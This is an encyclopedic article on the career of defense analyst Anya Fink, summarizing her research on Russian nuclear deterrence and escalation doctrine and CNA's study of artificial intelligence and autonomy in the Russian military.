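# Anya Fink: career and research on Russian nuclear strategy and military AI

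## Education and career up to joining CNA

Anya Fink is a specialist in Russian military thought and nuclear weapons. Her latest confirmed post is Analyst in U.S. Defense Policy at the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research staff of the US Congress. She has that title in the service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on strategic nuclear forces. Her work up to 2016 appeared under the name Anya Loukianova (Anna Loukianova on the title page of her dissertation), and her later work under Anya Loukianova Fink, Anya Fink or Anya L. Fink.

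Before moving to Congress, Fink was a research analyst at CNA, a nonprofit research organization in Arlington, Virginia, that runs the federally funded Center for Naval Analyses. *Experts in Residence*, an event page from the University of Maryland's School of Public Policy, lists the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Justice among CNA's clients. She worked in CNA's Russia Studies Program, which studies Russia's armed forces and strategy, largely from Russian-language public sources. CNA (2025) traces that method to its studies of Soviet naval doctrine in the 1960s. CNA's *Russia Studies Program* lists escalation, nuclear strategy, and Russian unmanned systems and artificial intelligence among the program's subjects.

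The program writes studies and runs workshops and wargames for US military and civilian leaders. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a private philanthropic foundation, funds some of the public work. CNA's *The Russian Way of War* credits a Carnegie grant for a series of reports on Russian military affairs, and the foundation's *CNA Corporation* (2023) records a 24-month grant for research on the war in Ukraine. Some of the program's studies are classified, so its analysts have probably written more than the published reports.

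### From nonproliferation to a doctorate

Fink began her career in nonproliferation, the effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Anya Loukianova*, an early author page, lists internships at the Institute for Defense & Disarmament Studies and the Brookings Institution, followed by a job as a research associate at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in Monterey, California. She also volunteered in the foreign affairs and defense division of the Congressional Research Service (CRS), according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Anya Loukianova Fink*. She has a master's degree in public and international affairs from the University of Pittsburgh.

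At the Martin Center she covered nuclear and missile issues in Russia and the other former Soviet states. In a representative paper from late 2008, *The International Uranium Enrichment Center at Angarsk*, Loukianova examined a Russian plan to sell other countries shares in a uranium enrichment company. Enrichment makes reactor fuel but can also make bomb material, so suppliers would like fewer countries to do it. Under the plan, a member state would give up enriching uranium at home in return for an assured supply of fuel and a share of the profits, and the Russian technology would remain a "black box" to it. Loukianova argued that the project was best understood as a byproduct of diplomacy over Iran. Russia had offered Iran a joint enrichment venture in November 2005, Iran turned it down, and Russian officials then extended the idea to other countries. By November 2008 Kazakhstan held 10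 percent, Armenia and Ukraine were each due to take 10 percent, and Russia meant to keep 51. Russia still had no agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency on inspecting the material.

In 2009 she became a research associate at the University of Maryland's Center for International and Security Studies (CISSM). According to CISSM, the affiliation lasted until 2023, so it overlapped with several of her other jobs, including the one at CNA. For part of her doctoral studies she was also a program officer at the Stanley Foundation, where she managed international programs on countering nuclear terrorism and securing nuclear materials, according to the Nuclear Security Working Group's *Anya Fink*. From 2008 to 2014 she wrote occasionally for the blog Arms Control Wonk.

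Her doctoral research was on airspace security. She first addressed the subject in a May 2011 working paper, *Cooperative Airspace Security in the Euro-Atlantic Region* (Loukianova, 2011), which discussed how states in the region might jointly monitor and counter common threats in the air. Her dissertation, *Clouds of Suspicion* (Loukianova, 2016), opened with a near miss on March 3, 2014, when a Russian reconnaissance plane flying with its transponder off reportedly passed within 90 meters of a Scandinavian airliner near Malmö. She asked why the cooperative airspace arrangements that NATO and Russia had built over the previous two decades did so little to prevent such incidents or keep them from escalating.

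She studied three kinds of arrangement. The first was the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, under which states photograph one another's military sites from the air. The second was a set of radar projects that let neighbors share data on aircraft near their borders. The third was joint defense against aircraft and missiles, which made little progress. Loukianova (2016) summarized the findings in a policy brief, also titled *Clouds of Suspicion*. The arrangements improved relations between neighboring states. But the United States and NATO moved faster with Central and Eastern Europe than with Russia, and the radar networks they helped build there fit easily into NATO's air defenses once those countries joined. Moscow concluded that the cooperation could be directed against it and built up its own air defense network with former Soviet states. A shared NATO-Russia system for tracking hijacked aircraft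 reached final testing in 2013 but stopped in 2014 with the Ukraine crisis.

She recommended that governments strengthen Open Skies, restart the NATO-Russia radar exchange and extend it to military aircraft, including those flying with transponders off. She also wrote that such measures would fail without attention to the political causes of the behavior. This seems right, and it points to a difficulty with the study. NATO was enlarging at the same time, partly through the same radar projects, so case studies cannot easily separate the effects of enlargement from those of the measures.

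Her interest in escalation also becomes explicit in the dissertation. Escalation is the growth of a conflict in intensity, in the weapons used or in the area it covers. It is deliberate when one side chooses it, inadvertent when a side acts on purpose without realizing that the other will see the act as crossing a line, and accidental when nobody intended the act, as when a pilot strays off course or a crew fires by mistake. Loukianova considered the inadvertent and accidental kinds much harder to control.

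### RAND and the 2017 article on strategic deterrence

After the doctorate she spent a year as a Stanton Nuclear Security Fellow at RAND, a nonprofit research organization. According to the European Leadership Network's *Dr Anya Loukianova Fink*, her research there focused on Russian military writing about escalation. Her article in the July/August 2017 issue of the magazine *Arms Control Today* draws on that literature and sets out most of the ideas she takes for granted in her later work.

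*The Evolving Russian Concept of Strategic Deterrence* (Fink, 2017) starts by distinguishing the Russian concept from the threat of catastrophic nuclear retaliation that the term suggests to Western readers. The broader Russian concept means preventing and containing war by nonmilitary, conventional and nuclear means together. It applies continuously in peacetime and in war, even after deterrence in the Western sense has failed. It also includes compellence, which is pressure to make an opponent do something or stop doing it. Russian analysts describe all this as mainly defensive, but they also write that it should "induce fear" in opponents.

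Fink described the tools as a spectrum that begins with diplomacy, political pressure and "information war", which Russian officers say they learned by watching the West. She warned against overstating the importance of these tools, since the strategy ultimately rests on a credible threat of force. The middle of the spectrum consists of ordinary ground, air and naval forces and a newer group of non-nuclear weapons that Russia developed to rely less on nuclear ones early in a conflict. This group includes accurate long-range cruise missiles and short-range ballistic missiles, air and missile defenses, and cyber and electronic means of disrupting an enemy's communications and surveillance.

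At the far end are nuclear weapons, which are either strategic or nonstrategic. Strategic weapons are long-range. The Congressional Research Service lists the US ones as land-based intercontinental missiles, long-range submarine missiles, and heavy bombers, which the US-Russian New START treaty limited until February 5, 2026. Nonstrategic weapons are those outside the long-range class limited by US-Russian treaties, and they usually have a shorter range. One example is a nuclear warhead on Russia's Iskander-M, a short-range missile that can also carry a conventional warhead. Fink described Russia's strategic forces as central to its deterrence of the West. She called the doctrine for its nonstrategic weapons opaque, though analysts had long linked it to the perceived weakness of Russia's conventional forces.

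Escalation management means using threats or limited force to keep a conflict from growing, or to end it on acceptable terms. A state may step up the violence either to gain a military advantage or to persuade the other side to stop. Fink thought the distinction important and noted that Russian analysts do not address it. An opponent under attack would have even more trouble telling which purpose the state had, so a strategy for controlling escalation could cause it.

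She then followed a hypothetical conflict with NATO through its stages. In a crisis, Russia would probably signal resolve by raising the readiness of some of its forces. Russian writers want tight political control at this point, but this conflicts with their desire for decisive effects in the first period of a war. Mobilization could convince both sides that war was coming anyway. Russia might next launch cyber and electronic attacks on Western command systems, and the West would probably respond in kind. Leaders on both sides would then know less about events when they needed to know more. Russia might also start to move nuclear warheads from central storage to bases. This might be meant to halt the conflict, but some Russian writings suggest it could instead heighten fears about how vulnerable those weapons were.

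Conventional missile strikes worried her more than any other part of the strategy. Russia's 2014 military doctrine had introduced the use of precision weapons as a "forceful" step in strategic deterrence, meant to coerce an opponent into halting military action. Russia had too few of these weapons to threaten the full range of Western military targets, so its analysts wrote about limited strikes that would inflict "deterrent damage" on weak spots such as command systems and transport hubs. They also discussed striking power stations, dams and chemical plants if that failed, with the theoretical aim of limiting civilian deaths.

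Fink doubted that this would work as intended. The doctrine did not specify when Russia would strike or how it would explain what the strike meant, a gap that at least one Russian commentator had also noticed. Damage to military targets might be only temporary. Strikes on the economy might stiffen an opponent's resolve, and simultaneous cyberattacks could make the aim unclear. An opponent might also mistake a conventional warning shot from a missile like the Iskander for a nuclear attack, a risk to which she found Russian authors paid little attention. She also offered a more reassuring reading, that Russia may have added a conventional step to signal that it would turn to nuclear weapons later than before.

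Fink was cautious about nuclear use itself. After NATO's 1999 bombing campaign over Kosovo, Russian military writers had suggested a single nuclear detonation, perhaps a small one, as a warning or to make an adversary back down. They usually held that Russia would no longer need this option once it had credible conventional missiles. By 2017 it had some, but its threshold for nuclear use remained ambiguous beyond a phrase in the doctrine about threats to the "existence of state". Some theorists liked the ambiguity. Fink quoted another Russian author who warned that even limited nuclear strikes could escalate to unlimited use.

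Her proposals combined firmness with restraint. She thought NATO could influence Russian calculations by strengthening its conventional forces and resilience, and she wanted the alliance to consider defenses against cruise missiles, especially around airfields and command posts. She also wanted the two sides to clarify their thresholds and settle their disputes over US missile defenses in Europe and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of ground-launched missiles. She thought they needed a working channel for crises, because the NATO-Russia Council had failed in past ones. Her proposals on military incidents came directly from her dissertation: more notice of exercises, fuller exchanges of military information, and common rules to stop aircraft from "buzzing" ships and other planes. She considered a shared commitment to avoid unintended nuclear use the most urgent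 step, and suggested that Washington and Moscow jointly reaffirm Ronald Reagan's statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

Fink's picture of Russian strategy is built largely from published doctrine and military journals, which are good evidence of what officers and theorists discuss but weaker evidence of what a Russian president would order. Her wording mostly reflects this difference. She writes that Russian writings "suggest" something, and says "presumably" where she is guessing. She also compared the theory with Russia's conduct and found a mixed record. In the Ukraine crisis that began in 2014, Russian diplomats and former officials made nuclear threats, aircraft flew dangerously close to ships, and Moscow denied supporting the separatists, all of which made it hard to believe that Russia could signal limits credibly. But after Turkey shot down a Russian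 warplane in 2015, Russian restraint and direct diplomacy kept the crisis contained.

After RAND, Fink was a Nuclear Security Working Group fellow in the US Senate office of Joe Donnelly, an Indiana Democrat. She then joined CNA, and the earliest article of hers that CNA lists is from September 2019. There she returned to the Russian literature on escalation, this time in long reports written with colleagues.

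## Research at CNA on Russian nuclear strategy

Fink's main work on escalation at CNA is *Russian Strategy for Escalation Management* (Kofman, Fink and Edmonds, 2020), an April 2020 report for US European Command, which is responsible for American forces in Europe. The report examines how Russian officers would try to keep a war under control once it had begun, which targets they would strike and why they expected this to work.

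The team collected more than 700 Russian-language articles published since 1991, mostly from military journals such as *Military Thought* and *Strategic Stability*. They summarized and coded all of them and judged about 150 directly relevant. Most of the writers were officers at the General Staff's research center, the Defense Ministry's research institutes or the academy of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate Russia's land-based intercontinental missiles. These writers develop concepts that planners may later use, so their articles are better evidence of military planning than newspaper commentary. A companion volume by Fink and Kofman (2020), also titled *Russian Strategy for Escalation Management*, covers their many disagreements.

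### From demonstration to nuclear use

Russian doctrine classifies conflicts by who is fighting and for what. A military threat is a real possibility of war, and a "threatened period" begins when war looks imminent. A local war has limited aims and stays within the borders of the states fighting it. A regional war involves several states, in practice often a coalition such as NATO, and a large-scale war sets coalitions or major powers against each other. Russian writers combine these categories with three phases of action, which they call demonstration, "adequate damage infliction" and retaliation. Kofman and colleagues translated a "deterrence ladder" that two Russian analysts published around 2010:

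| Scale of conflict | Main steps | Phase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Military threat | Raise readiness, test new weapons, threaten vital targets with conventional weapons | Demonstration |
| Threatened period | Threaten vital targets with conventional and nuclear weapons, carry out a single precision strike | Demonstration |
| Local war | Fight with ordinary forces, launch groups of precision strikes on enemy territory | Damage infliction |
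| Regional war | Launch mass precision strikes, use a nuclear weapon as a demonstration, carry out one or a few nonstrategic nuclear strikes on enemy forces | Damage infliction |
| Large-scale war | Carry out limited nuclear strikes on military and economic targets, use nonstrategic nuclear weapons en masse against enemy forces | Damage infliction |
| Nuclear war | Use strategic and nonstrategic nuclear weapons en masse | Retaliation |

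Suppose Russia quarrels with a small neighbor in NATO, and the alliance starts sending reinforcements. Russia puts units on alert, test-fires a missile and moves nuclear warheads from storage to the bases where their launchers are. If the reinforcements keep coming, it threatens the neighbor's power grid and perhaps fires one conventional missile, possibly at a third country. Fighting then breaks out on the border. Russia hits a port and a command center with conventional cruise missiles and waits to see whether the other side will negotiate.

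NATO enters the war in force, and the conventional strikes become much heavier. If Russia is still losing, its first nuclear strike might be over water or empty land, and the next might hit a group of enemy troops. Russia could use strategic weapons if the war spread further. At every step, it would hope that its opponent would rather settle than face the next strike. The order can vary. A crisis can become a regional war without first becoming a local one, and a clash with a NATO member probably would.

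The same unit can have more than one role. An Iskander-M missile brigade ordinarily supports an army by hitting targets up to 500 kilometers away. When it fires cruise missiles at vital infrastructure 500 to 2,000 kilometers away, it is part of the forces for strategic deterrence. An opponent watching the brigade leave its garrison would have trouble telling which role it had.

The theory depends on the size of each blow. Cold War planners thought in terms of "unacceptable damage", the level of destruction that would deter any attack. Russian writers still cite an American standard of 400 warheads, which US planners later reduced to 200. To manage escalation, the Russian writers want the much smaller "deterrent damage" that Fink had described in 2017. A 2010 Russian policy document defined it as damage greater than the benefit the aggressor expects from using force. Russia would inflict this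 damage in doses, increasing them according to the aggressor's reaction. Much of the intended effect is psychological, and planners might single out particular members of a coalition to weaken the whole.

Russian officers had not agreed on how large a dose should be, and as late as 2016 and 2017 they were still writing about the problem as unsolved. A young researcher at a Defense Ministry institute proposed targets that were hard to quantify, such as leaders' country homes, religious buildings and historical monuments. Another analyst warned that even small civilian losses needed careful thought. Setting the dose looks like the weakest part of the theory, because the victim decides how much damage is too much and might change its mind after the first missile lands.

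Kofman and colleagues worried that confidence in such plans might lead Russian leaders to take more risks short of war, because they would think they could manage a war's escalation. They criticized the United States for concentrating on how to fight a nuclear power while giving little thought to how such a war would end. They thought that telling Russian officers their strategy was dangerous would probably reinforce the officers' belief in it, since danger is part of how it works. They recommended discussions informed by the actual Russian reasoning.

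### The argument over "escalate to de-escalate"

American officials and analysts had a simpler account, in which Russia would use a nuclear weapon early in a conventional war to frighten NATO into stopping. Russia Matters' *Russian nuclear weapons* associates this account with Robert Work and James Winnefeld, two senior US defense officials of the Obama years. It also quotes Jay Ross, a US Army Reserve nuclear weapons officer, who preferred the older American term "escalation control" and traced the idea to the Cold War strategist Thomas Schelling.

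Russian journals contain good evidence for this account. In 1999, three Russian analysts published an article on using nuclear weapons "for the de-escalation of military actions", in steps that began with a strike on a desert or at sea. Another writer that year described regional nuclear deterrence as involving first use, possibly at any stage of an escalating attack. The account still has defenders in the US military. Air University's *Russian Views on Deterrence, Escalation Management & Conflict Termination* summarizes a 2025 thesis by Major Carlos Juarez, who argues that Russian doctrine supports deliberate escalation, potentially by a demonstrative or tactical nuclear strike, if a crisis is turning decisively against Russia.

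Kofman and colleagues called the phrase "simplistic and erroneous". They thought the idea of early nuclear use probably came from Russian debates of the late 1990s and mid-2000s, before Russia had the conventional missiles that later replaced nuclear weapons in the early steps. Even then, researchers close to the General Staff described limited nuclear use as an extreme measure. Russian officers also doubted that an opponent would believe a nuclear threat at the start of a small war, and some doubted that their own leaders would authorize nuclear use. "De-escalation" also had a more modest meaning in these writings than in the slogan. It could mean a pause for talks, or keeping a regional war from expanding.

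Both sides of the argument over the phrase accept that Russian officers have planned for limited nuclear first use to stop a war that Russia is losing. They differ mainly about how early it would come. The 2020 report has better evidence on timing because it follows the Russian military debate over three decades, but its answer depends on Russia having enough conventional missiles. In 2023 US intelligence warned that Russia's losses in Ukraine, including the precision munitions it had fired, could make it rely more on nuclear weapons. If Russia can no longer take the conventional steps first, the older idea of early nuclear use becomes relevant again.

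In June 2020, Kofman and Fink presented the findings to a wider audience in *Escalation Management and Nuclear Employment in Russian Military Strategy*, an article for the online magazine War on the Rocks. They credited the Russian defense establishment with "a mature system of deterrence" and a coherent strategy. "Coherent" seems generous, because the strategists behind it could not say how much damage would deter an adversary. The magazine republished the article in September 2022, when the collapse of Russian forces around Kharkiv had revived fears of nuclear use.

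### Security, status and arms control

The escalation reports deal with how Russia might use nuclear weapons. "Russia's Nuclear Weapons in a Multipolar World", a 2020 *Daedalus* article by Fink and Olga Oliker, another specialist in Russian security policy, addresses why Russia values them. One reason is security, since Russian leaders see the arsenal as protection against American attack or coercion, and US work on missile defense makes them more anxious to keep it modern. The other is status, since nuclear weapons assure Russia's place among the great powers at a time when its leaders expect power to be spread among several states and are unsure how the new order will work.

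Fink and Oliker found that some members of the Russian elite wanted to preserve existing arms control agreements or negotiate new ones, but that there was much doubt that Washington would accept terms that suited Russia. Russians regarded mutual vulnerability, in which neither side can escape retaliation, as the basis of stability, but the United States appeared to reject it. In the military journals, Kofman and colleagues found Russian analysts who considered Western proposals for talks on nonstrategic weapons a ploy to weaken Russia while NATO kept its conventional advantage. A proposal to reduce only nuclear weapons would have little appeal to anyone who held that view.

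### The 2024 report and the new doctrine

After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia made repeated nuclear threats, and Western governments continued to send weapons. *Moscow Does Not Believe in Tears* (Fink, Rosa-Hernandez and Overfield, 2024) examines what Russians thought had gone wrong. Fink worked on the study until February 2024, seven months before CNA published it, and wrote most of the chapter on military analysts. Gabriela Iveliz Rosa-Hernandez led the chapter on civilian experts and took over the study when Fink left. Cornell Overfield led the chapter on official policy. The study's forecast is therefore best read as the team's, and the military chapter as the closest to Fink's own work.

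The team used more than 200 speeches, articles and news items involving senior officials, 60 interviews with civilian experts or pieces by them, and 50 articles from *Military Thought*. Most of this material dated from February 2022 to November 2023. Officials make policy, and military analysts supply ideas for planning. Civilian experts argue loudly in public but probably have little effect on nuclear plans.

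Russian officials wanted nuclear threats to keep NATO out of the war, protect Russian territory and stop the flow of arms. They thought the threats had kept NATO out, partly protected Russian territory and mostly failed to stop the arms. With few exceptions, they insisted that Russia's doctrine was unchanged and adequate. Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, was the most aggressive. He said in September 2022 that the West would "swallow" Russian nuclear use in Ukraine, though it was unclear how far he spoke for the government.

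The civilian experts disagreed over a June 2023 article by Sergey Karaganov, a foreign policy expert with ties to Russia's Security Council. Karaganov wanted Russia to lower its threshold for nuclear use and show that it was ready to strike a NATO country such as Poland. Dmitry Trenin, a sympathetic commentator, agreed that Russia had to restore fear but doubted that the West would do nothing after a strike. Ivan Timofeev pointed out that if NATO retaliated, Russia would have to choose between defeat and larger nuclear strikes. Karaganov raised the proposal directly with President Vladimir Putin in October 2023, and Putin replied that he saw no need to change the doctrine.

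Military analysts proposed less dramatic remedies:

- A. K. Mar'in of the General Staff Academy's research center wanted Russia to combine nuclear weapons more effectively with conventional forces and with political, economic and informational pressure.
- A team at the Defense Ministry's 27th research institute wanted official documents to state more clearly when Russia would use its strategic weapons and what kinds of targets it might hit.
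- Officers connected with the Strategic Rocket Forces wanted more visible demonstrations, such as raising some missile units to their highest readiness or openly preparing a launch.

Officers in the Rocket Forces recommended a larger role for their own service, and some also argued for more money. None of the military articles called for using nonstrategic nuclear weapons earlier in a regional war. Fink and colleagues suggested that those weapons might already have a settled role, or that the military writers considered the subject too provocative because foreign readers might take an article as a signal.

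The team expected Russia to make more explicit nuclear threats, depending on how the war went and especially if Ukraine struck Russian territory in ways Russian leaders found unacceptable. They also listed signs of change to watch for, including a new doctrinal document. CNA cleared the report for release on September 20, 2024. Five days later Putin announced changes to the doctrine, and on November 19 he signed the new version, just after Washington allowed Ukraine to fire American long-range missiles into Russia.

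The revised doctrine names five situations in which Russia might use nuclear weapons:

1. Russia has reliable information that ballistic missiles are on their way to its territory or that of its allies.
2. An enemy uses nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction against Russia, its allies, or Russian forces and facilities abroad.
3. An enemy attacks state or military sites that Russia needs for nuclear retaliation.
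4. A conventional attack on Russia or Belarus creates a critical threat to its sovereignty or territorial integrity.
5. Russia has reliable information that aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or similar weapons have been launched en masse and are crossing its border.

The previous version, from June 2020, listed four conditions for nuclear use. It allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only when "the very existence of the state" was in jeopardy, which is stricter than the new fourth condition, and it had no equivalent of the fifth. The 2024 text also treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack by both, which plainly describes Ukraine and its backers.

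The forecast correctly identified the direction of the change and what would prompt it. But it was so broad that almost any stronger threat would have confirmed it, and the team did not predict that the doctrine itself would change within weeks. The revised doctrine included some of the explicit conditions that the 27th institute's authors had asked for. It also gave Karaganov a lower threshold on paper, but not a stated policy of preemptive strikes on NATO. It is uncertain how much lower the real threshold became, since Putin would still decide what counts as a critical threat.

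### The theory and the war in Ukraine

Russia's conduct in Ukraine fits parts of the 2020 account well. The ladder assigns conventional weapons to a local war, and Russia kept to them even after serious defeats in 2022. On November 21, 2024, two days after the new doctrine took effect, Russia struck the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, which carried no nuclear warhead. The strike resembles the ladder's early steps, which include showing off new weapons and single strikes, although it came almost three years into the war. The theory also predicted that nuclear threats would have little effect in a smaller conflict, and Russia's threats did not stop Western arms deliveries.

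The idea of controlled doses of damage has held up less well. Russia repeatedly attacked Ukraine's power grid from October 2022, but Ukraine kept fighting. Fink had warned in 2017 that strikes on an economy might stiffen an opponent's resolve. The one large war available as evidence does not support the theory's central claim about how people react to limited damage. It is an imperfect test, however, because Russia was arguably trying to wear Ukraine down rather than send a measured warning to NATO. Nobody has tested the theory on NATO, which Russian officers mainly had in mind when they designed it.

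A 2025 study from RUSI, a British defense research institute, argues that Russian fears of US counterforce, meaning attacks on Russia's nuclear weapons, became especially acute after 2017 and could limit Russia's ability to use nuclear weapons in a graduated way (carried online by The Republic of Agora, 2025). A country that fires one nuclear weapon and waits must trust that the rest of its arsenal will survive the wait. If it does not, it has a reason to fire many at once or none at all.

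This conflicts with the 2020 report, which found that Russian analysts had largely rebutted the fear of a disarming conventional strike. Fink's chapter in the 2024 report contains evidence for the RUSI view. In 2023 two authors, one from the Rocket Forces' command, described a surprise American conventional attack that would destroy 65 to 70 percent of Russia's strategic nuclear forces, with missile defenses stopping the rest. They had an interest in making the threat look large because they wanted the Rocket Forces to lead the response. Still, the fear had reappeared in an authoritative journal, and a strategy of gradual nuclear steps looks less secure than it did in 2020.

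Like Fink's 2017 article, all this research relies on published theory, which may not match secret plans. Kofman and colleagues acknowledged that political leaders might find the officers' options too risky, and that articles can serve a particular branch's interests or send a message to foreign readers. The 2020 team could not obtain the full text of the 2010 Russian document that defined deterrent damage, so they knew the official definition of this central term only secondhand.

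The Ukraine war illustrates how much such sources can leave out. US assessments pointed to a growing Russian warhead stockpile, but Fink and colleagues found no discussion of this in the wartime military articles they examined. In March 2023 Putin announced that Russia would station nonstrategic nuclear weapons in Belarus. The team considered this the boldest change in Russian nuclear policy of the period, but found no public calls for it from any of the three groups.

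## CNA's study of artificial intelligence in Russia

While Fink was writing about escalation, CNA's Russia Studies Program was also running a yearlong study of artificial intelligence (AI) in Russia for the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which had been helping the US military adopt AI since 2018. The team published more than twenty biweekly newsletters, then brought the results together in a long report, *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues, 2021), which covers government policy, business, education, the armed forces and foreign partnerships.

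The team worked from Russian-language laws, official statements, company publicity, military journals and conference papers. For the military chapter it relied more on Russian news reports, which often repeat what a manufacturer or ministry has announced. Edmonds and colleagues warned that many of the people who speak and write about AI in Russia do not necessarily understand it. They consulted CNA's specialists on the technology but said the report was not primarily a technical review. It is therefore a better guide to what Russian institutions wanted and announced than to what their machines could do.

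### Fink's part in the project

The clearest record of Fink's own work is a Defense Department form attached to issue 5 of the newsletter, dated July 1, 2020, which lists the author as "The Russia Studies Program (Anya Fink)". The project page, CNA's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*, lists her as a contact with Jeffrey Edmonds and Samuel Bendett. Edmonds was her co-author on research about escalation, and Bendett had already written about Russian ground robots and Russia's technology partnership with China. The main report credits its eight authors jointly, so its findings are best treated as the team's.

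Issue 5 of CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020) consists of fourteen short news items, each with a comment, and a longer profile of one institution. Most of the items cover civilian topics. The communications ministry withdrew a bill on big data after business groups complained that it protected neither intellectual property nor citizens' data. Facial recognition cameras were in more than 1,600 schools, with plans for over 43,000.

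One military item describes software for making the engines of the Yak-130 jet trainer. Engineers enter data on an engine's parts, and the software builds a digital copy and predicts how the engine will perform, which reduces the number of physical tests. The same item covers a proposal for helicopter crews to control drones. All the targeting data would go into an automated command system, which would assign forces to each task. The comment adds that such systems were still in development and testing, and that they would help analyze intelligence "for decision by the human operator".

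The profile describes the Advanced Research Foundation, a state body founded in 2012 and roughly comparable to DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for experimental technology. Its projects included Marker, a ground robot for testing navigation, machine vision and group behavior. The foundation expected the operator's role in such robots to shrink gradually. The issue thus includes both sides of a Russian disagreement that the main report covers in much more detail.

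### State money and scarce specialists

Edmonds and colleagues found that the Russian state led AI development, mostly through companies it owned. The largest in defense was Rostec, a conglomerate of about 800 companies and institutes. In 2018 the Defense Ministry opened a research town called ERA, where young officers work with civilian engineers. A year later, the ministry made ERA its main center for AI research. State money gave researchers basic support that private investors were not providing, but some Russians worried that it discouraged risk-taking. The team could not tell whether privately owned companies were joining the military effort.

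The shortage of specialists looked harder to fix. Technically trained Russians were leaving for better-paid jobs abroad, and the effects of the Soviet collapse lingered. The government responded with school programs, competitions and new degrees. The October 8, 2021 issue of CNA's newsletter *AI and Autonomy in Russia*, which continued after the main report, describes subsidies for 10 new bachelor's and 40 new master's programs in AI. The armed forces were also trying out a five-year course for officers who would command drone units, which until then had been a secondary specialty. These programs take years to produce graduates, so they could not have relieved the shortage quickly.

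### Information and faster decisions

Russian officers mainly wanted AI to help them handle information. The Soviet army had great firepower but had trouble "seeing" the battlefield, and Russian forces had the same problem in the 2008 war with Georgia. After watching American air campaigns in Yugoslavia, Iraq and Libya, officers also feared a sudden attack by large numbers of precision missiles. A defender in such an attack must track many objects at different speeds and heights and quickly decide which to shoot at.

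In a June 2019 exercise in Crimea, an automated command system linked air defense missiles, aircraft and the Black Sea Fleet against a simulated attack by 70 cruise missiles. People operated the system, though the Defense Ministry expected a later version to detect targets and allocate missiles without them. At the national level, Defense Minister Sergei Shoigu said in December 2019 that the ministry had a system that compared current military movements with those before past wars. The system would act as an "alarm clock" if the ships and aircraft gathering in a region resembled the forces assembled against Yugoslavia. Edmonds and colleagues found little public explanation of how the system coded past conflicts or learned from mistakes. Few wars are similar enough to compare in this way, so Shoigu's claim deserves some doubt.

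The report also covers nuclear forces. Russian planners who feared a disarming American strike hoped AI would improve early warning and help them plan a response in the few minutes available. Contributors to *Military Thought* wanted AI to analyze the situation and people to make the final decision to launch.

An older Soviet system, Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand", follows a similar principle. Leaders switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors detect a nuclear attack and the leadership is unable to act, it can order retaliation, but analysts believe a human crew must check the situation first. Edmonds and colleagues inferred from this design that Russia prefers semiautomatic systems to fully automatic ones. The inference is plausible for nuclear weapons, where a false alarm could be catastrophic, but weaker for drones or mines.

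### The dispute over the human operator

Autonomy is a machine's ability to do some or all of a task without a person directing each step. When a human is in the loop, a person must take part in a decision before the system acts on it. Russian officials and officers disagreed about how long humans would remain in the loop.

President Vladimir Putin said in December 2020 that AI would never replace people and should be their "faithful assistants". Yuri Borisov, a former deputy defense minister, argued that technology made by humans would not work without them. Some military analysts doubted that AI could replace a commander, because there was too little training data for it to produce resourceful or high-risk solutions. But Colonel-General Vladimir Zarudnitsky, head of the General Staff's academy, considered the move toward greater autonomy inevitable. Three colonels writing in *Military Thought*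 in January 2021 imagined a single network in which AI systems would find targets and decide on attacks among themselves. Beliefs about American and Chinese intentions seem to have encouraged this sense of inevitability.

Edmonds and colleagues noted that nobody had explained where human control would end and independent action begin. The two camps may also disagree less than they seem to. Zarudnitsky described a change from controlling a robot to "setting tasks for the robot". Vitaly Davydov, deputy head of the Advanced Research Foundation, predicted that robots would replace soldiers but added that a person would set the task and keep control. An officer who tells a machine to destroy any tank in a valley has set the task without approving each shot, and both camps could call that human control.

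The Russian Defense Ministry's encyclopedia defined a robotic system as one that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on it, either autonomously or with an operator in the control loop. This definition does not distinguish between armed and unarmed machines. The US directive that Edmonds and colleagues compared it with is more exact. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human input, even if a supervisor can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or groups of targets, that a person has selected.

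### A worked example: the Altius drone

The Altius, a large Russian drone in development since 2011, illustrates the difference. It was expected to stay in the air for 24 to 48 hours, fly up to 10,000 kilometers and carry up to a ton of bombs and missiles.

At the time of the report, operators controlled Russian military drones at every stage of flight. An Altius flown this way is a remotely controlled aircraft. A satellite link, which the manufacturer presented in 2019, lets the operator fly the drone from much farther away but does not make it more autonomous.

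Suppose the pilot of a Su-57 fighter finds a missile launcher and sends its coordinates to the Altius drone. According to the plans, the drone would plot a route around enemy air defenses, work out where to release its bombs, attack and fly home without further help. Because a person would have picked the target, the Altius would be a semi-autonomous weapon by the American definition. The plans also had the drone detecting and attacking launchers and command posts independently, which would make it an autonomous weapon if nobody had to select the target.

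The Russian sources promised "artificial intelligence elements" without making clear whether these would plan routes, recognize targets, or both, which leaves open how much AI the drone would contain. Software can find a route past known radars by following fixed rules, and robots have planned paths for decades. Recognizing a camouflaged launcher in a video image is much harder and would probably require a neural network, a program that learns from examples.

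Other entries are vague in the same way. The makers of the POM-3 land mine claimed it could tell a soldier from a farmer by the vibrations of their footsteps. Edmonds and colleagues pointed out that weapons have long recognized targets by such signatures, as sea mines do with the sound of ships, and that it was unclear what AI the mine used. They were equally doubtful about the AI in Poseidon, a nuclear-powered and nuclear-armed underwater drone, since finding a path across an open ocean is fairly simple.

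### More than 150 systems

In June 2021, Lieutenant General Michael Groen, who headed the office that commissioned the report, told *National Defense* magazine that the study had identified more than 150 "AI-enabled" military systems in various stages of development (Tadjdeh, 2021, *Algorithmic Warfare*).

The number evidently comes from Appendix D, a table with 151 rows. One sea mine, called Surface, appears twice, which leaves 150 separate entries, although a few of them cover more than one model. Of the 151 rows:

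- 32 describe systems in production, including one in limited production.
- 38 describe fielded or partly fielded prototypes, which in the report's terms usually means a small number undergoing thorough tests, sometimes in Syria.
- 81 describe earlier work, from basic research to prototypes in development.

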